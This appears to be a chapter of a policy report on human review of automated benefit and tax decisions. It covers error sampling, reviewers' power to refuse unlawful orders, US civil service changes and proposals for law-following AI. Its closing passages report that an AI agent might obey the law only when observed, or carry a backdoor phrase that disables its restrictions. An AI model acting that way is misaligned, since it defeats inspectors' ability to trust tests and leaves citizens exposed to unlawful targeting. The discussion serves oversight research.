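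Sending uncertain cases to reviewers fails when the software gives its wrong decisions high confidence scores. Australia's Robodebt software, for example, had no basis for treating its averaged incomes as uncertain. If confidence scores are unrelated to errors, reviewing the least certain tenth of cases will on average catch no more errors than reviewing a random tenth. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) found that letting a model decline its uncertain cases can improve average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. If a model is often wrong about recent immigrants but seldom gives those cases low confidence scores, for example, few of its mistakes about them will reach a human.

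It is safer not to rely only on the software's own confidence score to decide which cases a person reviews. The EDPS recommends that software for welfare claims alert an official to cases that don't fit its criteria, such as those where income records conflict with the claimant's declaration. An office could also send every refusal above a certain amount to a reviewer, whatever the software's confidence score.

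This approach also brings additional legal requirements, because software alone makes 900,000 of the decisions in the example, and those with significant effects count as solely automated. An EU office would need a law that authorises them, and a UK office would have to provide the required safeguards.

### What random samples can detect

An office that can't review every decision properly can still find out how often its decisions are wrong. Suppose it picks 2,000 of a million decisions at random and has experienced officials spend an hour on each without seeing the original result. This takes 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time official works in a year. If 2% of all decisions are wrong, the officials should find about 40 errors. The office can then estimate that between about 1.4% and 2.6% of its decisions are wrong, provided the officials judge correctly.

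The sample would almost certainly include cases with a common fault. If a miscoded rule affects one decision in 200, about ten of the sampled cases should have it, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 20,000. Rare faults are harder to find. A fault that affects one decision in 2,000 harms 500 people a year, but the sample has about a 37% chance of missing it. A general sample can also include too few cases from a small group of claimants, since a group that makes up 1% of the caseload would contribute only about 20.

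The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. An office that oversamples these cases must adjust for this when it estimates its overall error rate, or its decisions will look worse than they are.

Sampling does very little for people whose cases nobody picks. The 40 errors in the example are 0.2% of the 20,000, and the other people with wrong decisions would have to appeal or wait. The EDPS also warns that harm may already have happened by the time a sample reveals it. The UK regulator doesn't consider spot checks meaningful human involvement.

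Sampling can help many people outside the sample if the office looks for the cause of each error. When a sampled case reveals a wrong rule or a faulty data feed, the office can search its records for every decision with the same fault and reopen them. That is much more work than correcting 40 files, and an office that has cut its staff to five reviewers may have nobody to do it.

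## Whether review keeps control of the state distributed

Control of the state is distributed when the state can act only if many separate officials, each able to refuse, do their part. An office that replaces about 200 officials with software and five reviewers needs far fewer people's cooperation to do something unlawful. Human review could help keep control distributed, so it might be worth having even where it does little for accuracy. Direct evidence is scarce, and the case for review on these grounds rests mostly on argument and historical analogy.

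### The argument from refusal

The argument has four steps:

1. A ruler cannot audit, arrest or cut off thousands of people alone. Officials have to do the work.
2. Officials can refuse, delay, keep a record or tell outsiders. A ruler who expects this may never give the order.
3. Software can do the officials' work, and it normally follows the instructions of whoever controls it. The ruler then needs only the few people who run it.
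4. If the law requires an official to approve each decision, the ruler needs those officials' cooperation again.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the first three steps in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have so far needed help from others, such as soldiers and civil servants, but that a leader whose AI systems were loyal only to him could do without it.

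Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to government in general. They think states serve people's interests partly because people staff them at every level and can question or refuse orders. They also list greater control as one reason for a government to automate. Honest and dishonest governments could want the same system, because software that a government successfully controls doesn't take bribes, build a power base of its own or object on grounds of conscience.

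Their evidence is indirect. They point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and tend to respond less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. That supports the general idea but concerns taxpayers rather than caseworkers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The narrower argument about officials doesn't depend on that assumption, because quite simple software had already replaced officials in Michigan and in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

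Some officials have refused. In September 1972, White House counsel John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency (the IRS), a list of people connected with George McGovern's campaign against President Nixon and asked him to open tax investigations into them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and handed it to a congressional committee the following year. The committee's staff found no evidence that the agency had acted on it.

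Refusal can work, but this example is only partly encouraging for human review. The two men who blocked the request were the head of the agency and a member of the cabinet, and the president could have dismissed them at any time. Their position was very different from that of a clerk with a queue of files. The agency's staff also didn't refuse everything. From 1969 to 1973, one of its units kept files on thousands of activists and political groups.

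### What a reviewer of single cases can see

The rules in Europe, Canada and the US mainly exist to correct errors in individual decisions. A reviewer checks a case against a policy but can't veto the policy, even if it is unlawful, as Robodebt showed.

Selective enforcement is even harder for a reviewer to stop. Suppose a government wants to punish people who signed a petition against it by stopping their benefits. Many claimants have missed an appointment or reported a change late, so the government doesn't have to invent grounds. Its software could search for such faults among the signatories and leave everyone else alone. The reviewer opens a file, finds the missed appointment and approves the refusal. Her decision is correct on the facts in front of her, but she never sees that the claimant's file was searched because of the petition.

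O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, imagine a version of this at the IRS, where AI agents could pick the government's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision that the victims could use in court. If software had applied Dean's list this way, officials reviewing each audit might have found nothing wrong. American courts might not have helped much either. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, notes that US law has long largely barred judges from reviewing agencies' enforcement choices, to keep them from second-guessing an agency's priorities.

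The data for this kind of targeting can be linked to the benefits system. According to Recanati (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, people in Venezuela need a particular identity card to get state benefits, and the government uses the card to track things such as voting history.

A reviewer is more useful against crude abuse. If the software refused the signatories without grounds, she would see refusals that nothing in the file supported. She would also have a personal reason not to approve them, because a court might convict an official who knowingly signed unlawful orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan quote the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who regards the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates as a powerful check on the executive. Software can't be punished this way, so having a named human in the process is a real advantage, provided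 that she knows what she is signing.

### How many people would have to refuse

The office from the earlier staffing example makes 1 million decisions a year. Suppose its minister orders it to refuse 10,000 claimants because they signed the petition. Suppose also that each official who handles these cases has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider, and that nobody reassigns the cases of officials who disobey.

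| How the office works | Officials who handle cases | Targeted cases for each | Refusals needed to protect half the targets | Chance that at least one tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide every case | 202 | about 50 | 101 | 87% |
| Officials review every output for 15 minutes | 152 | about 66 | 76 | 78% |
| Officials review every output for 30 seconds | 5 | 2,000 | 3 | 5% |
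| Software decides alone | 0 | – | Nobody can refuse | 0% |

Proper review seems to preserve most of the protection and 30-second review almost none, but the last column assumes that everyone who handles the cases knows about the order. That is realistic only when officials decide the cases themselves, because somebody has to tell them whom to refuse, whereas reviewers don't need to know. At 15 minutes a case, each reviewer would see about 6,600 files a year. Only about one in 100 would belong to a signatory, and nothing would distinguish it from the rest. If only a tenth of the 152 reviewers realized what was happening, the chance that at least one of them told an outsider would fall from 78% to about 14%.

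Somebody also has to change the software, which might take three or four people. They would know about the order, but they are too few to make disclosure likely, and the minister can choose them for their loyalty.

The 1% figure is invented, and real officials influence each other. Others may join the first person to object if she keeps her job, or keep quiet if a manager fires her.

The assumption that refused cases stay refused is also optimistic, because a manager can normally give them to somebody else. An ordinary caseworker can therefore delay an order but seldom stop it. Stopping it usually takes someone whose approval every case needs, such as the head of the agency, its chief lawyer or the official who releases the payments. Two people of this kind stopped Dean's list. Having many officials mainly makes the public more likely to find out about an order. A rule that requires more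 reviewers would therefore do more to expose the order, if the reviewers can see the pattern, than to stop it.

### Reviewers whom the government can replace

An official who expects to lose her job for refusing an order has a strong reason to comply, and the law gives her only limited support. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, but the extent of the civil servants' right is unclear (O'Keefe et al., 2025).

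Most career employees of the US government can appeal their dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In February 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, issued a rule that takes this right away from a new category of "policy-influencing" staff, called Schedule Policy/Career. The president decides which positions to move into this category. The rule also ended employees' guaranteed right to appeal the move, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*.

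On 3 June President Trump moved about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions into Schedule Policy/Career. Roughly 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale, according to FEDmanager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*. The change therefore hardly affects the staff who would review individual claims, but it does affect some of the people who could stop a whole policy. Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* reports that the converted employees include attorneys who determine whether an agency's actions are legal.

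More transfers may follow. The administration had earlier expected to move 50,000 people, according to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. The June order is probably only the first, according to the legal publication Lawfare, which cautions that the order did not move everyone with a listed job title. The Justice Department alone employs more than 10,000 attorneys.

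The new category also affects employees who would report an abuse rather than refuse to take part. OPM maintains that agencies still may not retaliate against whistleblowers in this category. But the employing agency now enforces that ban instead of the Office of Special Counsel, a separate body that investigates such complaints, so an employee who exposes her agency must rely on that agency to protect her. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) challenges the scheme in court, arguing that it strips career staff of protections that Congress required.

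The administration claims a still broader power to dismiss employees directly under Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, without following civil service law. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, was one of the employees it dismissed this way. The government wanted her to take her complaint to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Judge Jesse Furman rejected this in April 2026, reasoning that a dismissal based only on the Constitution fell outside the board's process, according to CBS News. In October he held that such dismissals violate both civil service law and the separation of powers, as Wagner reported in *Judge* (2026).

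Judge Michael Nachmanoff ruled against the government in a similar case brought by Mary Comans, a former senior official at the federal disaster agency. Lawfare reports that he asked whether limits on dismissing such an official stop the president from carrying out his constitutional duty, and answered with "a clear 'no'". George Chuzi, a lawyer who represents dismissed employees, argues that both rulings matter to other career staff who received similar letters (Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*).

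These rulings may not last. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the government had told her only that her service did not fit its priorities. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's broad language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. In June, the full federal appeals court that handles civil service cases agreed to consider Article II dismissals, as Wagner (2026) reported in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*. Most reviewers still have legal protections for now, but nobody can be sure how effective those protections will be.

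Walters and Shultz refused without having job security, so it can't be the only reason officials refuse. They may have feared prosecution, cared about their reputations, or simply thought the request was wrong. A clerk with less money and no public standing probably needs job security more than they did.

### Rules that the government can change

A government can also change the rule that requires reviewers. This is easy in the US and Canada because the US memorandum and the Canadian directive are not statutes. US agencies can also waive human oversight if it would seriously impede critical operations. That might include oversight by a reviewer who blocked an unlawful operation, though FedScoop found hardly any waivers in April 2026.

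European governments have less freedom because no member state can amend the GDPR alone. But a leader who controls the national legislature could use the exceptions to Article 22, subject to court review.

National security is the largest gap. Vought's memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a National Security System, a legal category made up mainly of military and intelligence systems, and refers agencies to other policies for it. Canada's directive has a similar exclusion. The GDPR does not apply to national security activities, and the EU's AI Act leaves out systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The US memorandum still covers some coercive uses, such as the face-recognition app that immigration agents use. But surveillance by intelligence agencies, which a government could easily turn against its opponents, is mostly outside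 the rules on human review.

### The case against official resistance

Officials who have the power to refuse bad orders can also refuse good ones. Local registrars in the southern United States once used their discretion over literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests in the worst areas and allowed the federal government to send its own examiners. Control had been widely distributed among the registrars, and voters were better off when the registrars lost it. Software that applied one fair rule to every applicant would also have been better than the registrars.

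Elected governments can also reasonably complain about officials who resist them. The February rule records the president's view that "policy resistance is a significant problem", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026). The June order, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, argues that dismissal procedures are too hard to use, citing findings that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for serious underperformance. If voters choose a government that promises stricter benefit rules, a caseworker who quietly ignores those rules is overriding the voters.

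The two sides disagree partly about how to judge the same conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* reports the accusation that federal workers tried to "thwart and subvert" Trump in his first term, including by leaking to the press and working with his opponents in Congress. It also quotes a former Food and Drug Administration official who fears that easier dismissal will endanger staff who believe a policy is dangerous or illegal. Walters went to Congress too, when he gave it Nixon's list. His case is easy to defend because using tax audits against opponents is an abuse whoever is president. Many orders are less clearly abusive, and any protection strong enough to cover Walters will also cover some officials who merely dislike a policy.

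Engstrom adds that automation can make government more accurate and more faithful to the law. Extra procedures can weaken a government that is already too cautious, and wealthy people and companies are often best at exploiting them.

Software is also easier to audit than officials are. An auditor can run the same 1,000 claims through it twice, changing only whether the claimant signed the petition, and count how many results change. Nobody can do this reliably with 202 officials, who might remember the first file or behave better because they know they are being tested. But the auditor needs the version of the software that made the real decisions, along with the data it used. The agency usually holds both, and if it can alter or delete them, the audit may show only what the agency wants.

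### Other restraints on power

Courts and appeal bodies can rule that a whole policy is unlawful, which a reviewer can't do. They restrain the government best when it can't replace their members. The US Merit Systems Protection Board looks weak by this standard, because *Slaughter* affects its heads, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Supreme Court declined to let the president remove a governor of the Federal Reserve at will, reasoning that the central bank doesn't exercise executive power. An appeal body within a benefits agency would have trouble claiming the same exception.

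US immigration judges are in a similar position. They decide whether the government may deport people, but they work for the Justice Department. One whom the administration dismissed under Article II may now challenge the dismissal in court (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). The president can't dismiss ordinary federal judges, who have life tenure, but they are slower and depend on somebody bringing a case. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also note that immunity doctrines often protect the government and its staff from paying for unlawful acts.

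A statute would make the duty to review harder to revoke, though not permanent, as New York's short-lived requirement shows. It could also give people a right that a court would enforce. Case reviewers miss changes to the rules or the model, but a statute could require an outside body to approve those changes before they affect anyone. That body could then stop an order with a single refusal.

Records held outside the agency would help detect abuse. The agency could send an auditor or a court a copy of each day's decisions, the software version and any changes to it. If the data are too sensitive to share, it could instead send a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the records. Any later change to the records would produce a different code, so the auditor could detect tampering without having read the files. Outside records would not reveal anything the agency never recorded, and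 someone would still have to look for suspicious patterns. This proposal is based on how the technique works, and there is little evidence from government offices on whether it deters abuse.

The most ambitious alternative is to build software that itself refuses unlawful orders, which O'Keefe et al. call law-following AI. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their users and break the law whenever that served those users. They base the duty to refuse partly on the ordinary law of agency, under which employees and other agents owe obedience only to lawful instructions. They argue that AI agents should have legal duties but need not have legal rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, looks to Spanish law for an existing analogue.

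O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could fund government AI agents only if the agency first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. They consider this most important for surveillance, policing, prosecution and prison. In the petition example, an agent that recognised the order as unlawful would refuse to carry it out in all 10,000 cases, whereas a caseworker who refused would protect about 50 people until her manager reassigned their cases.

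But copies of one model will tend to make the same choice. If somebody removes the restriction or finds a way round it, every copy may comply, and there may be no dissenting colleague to expose that person. Whoever trains the model decides which orders it will refuse, so this power could end up with one company or one government office. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that designers can make AI systems refuse some commands, but people disagree about what the limits should be. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open which laws the agents should follow and what the agents should do when the law is unclear. They also expect a dispute over whether Congress may impose such a requirement, because the president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

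Testing is difficult as well. An inspector could order the software to cut off people who signed a petition and see whether it refuses. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that an agent might follow the law only when it is under observation, or contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its restrictions. Even an accurate test covers only the version that the inspector received. The agency could later install a different one, so somebody outside it would have to keep checking that the software in use is the software that passed.
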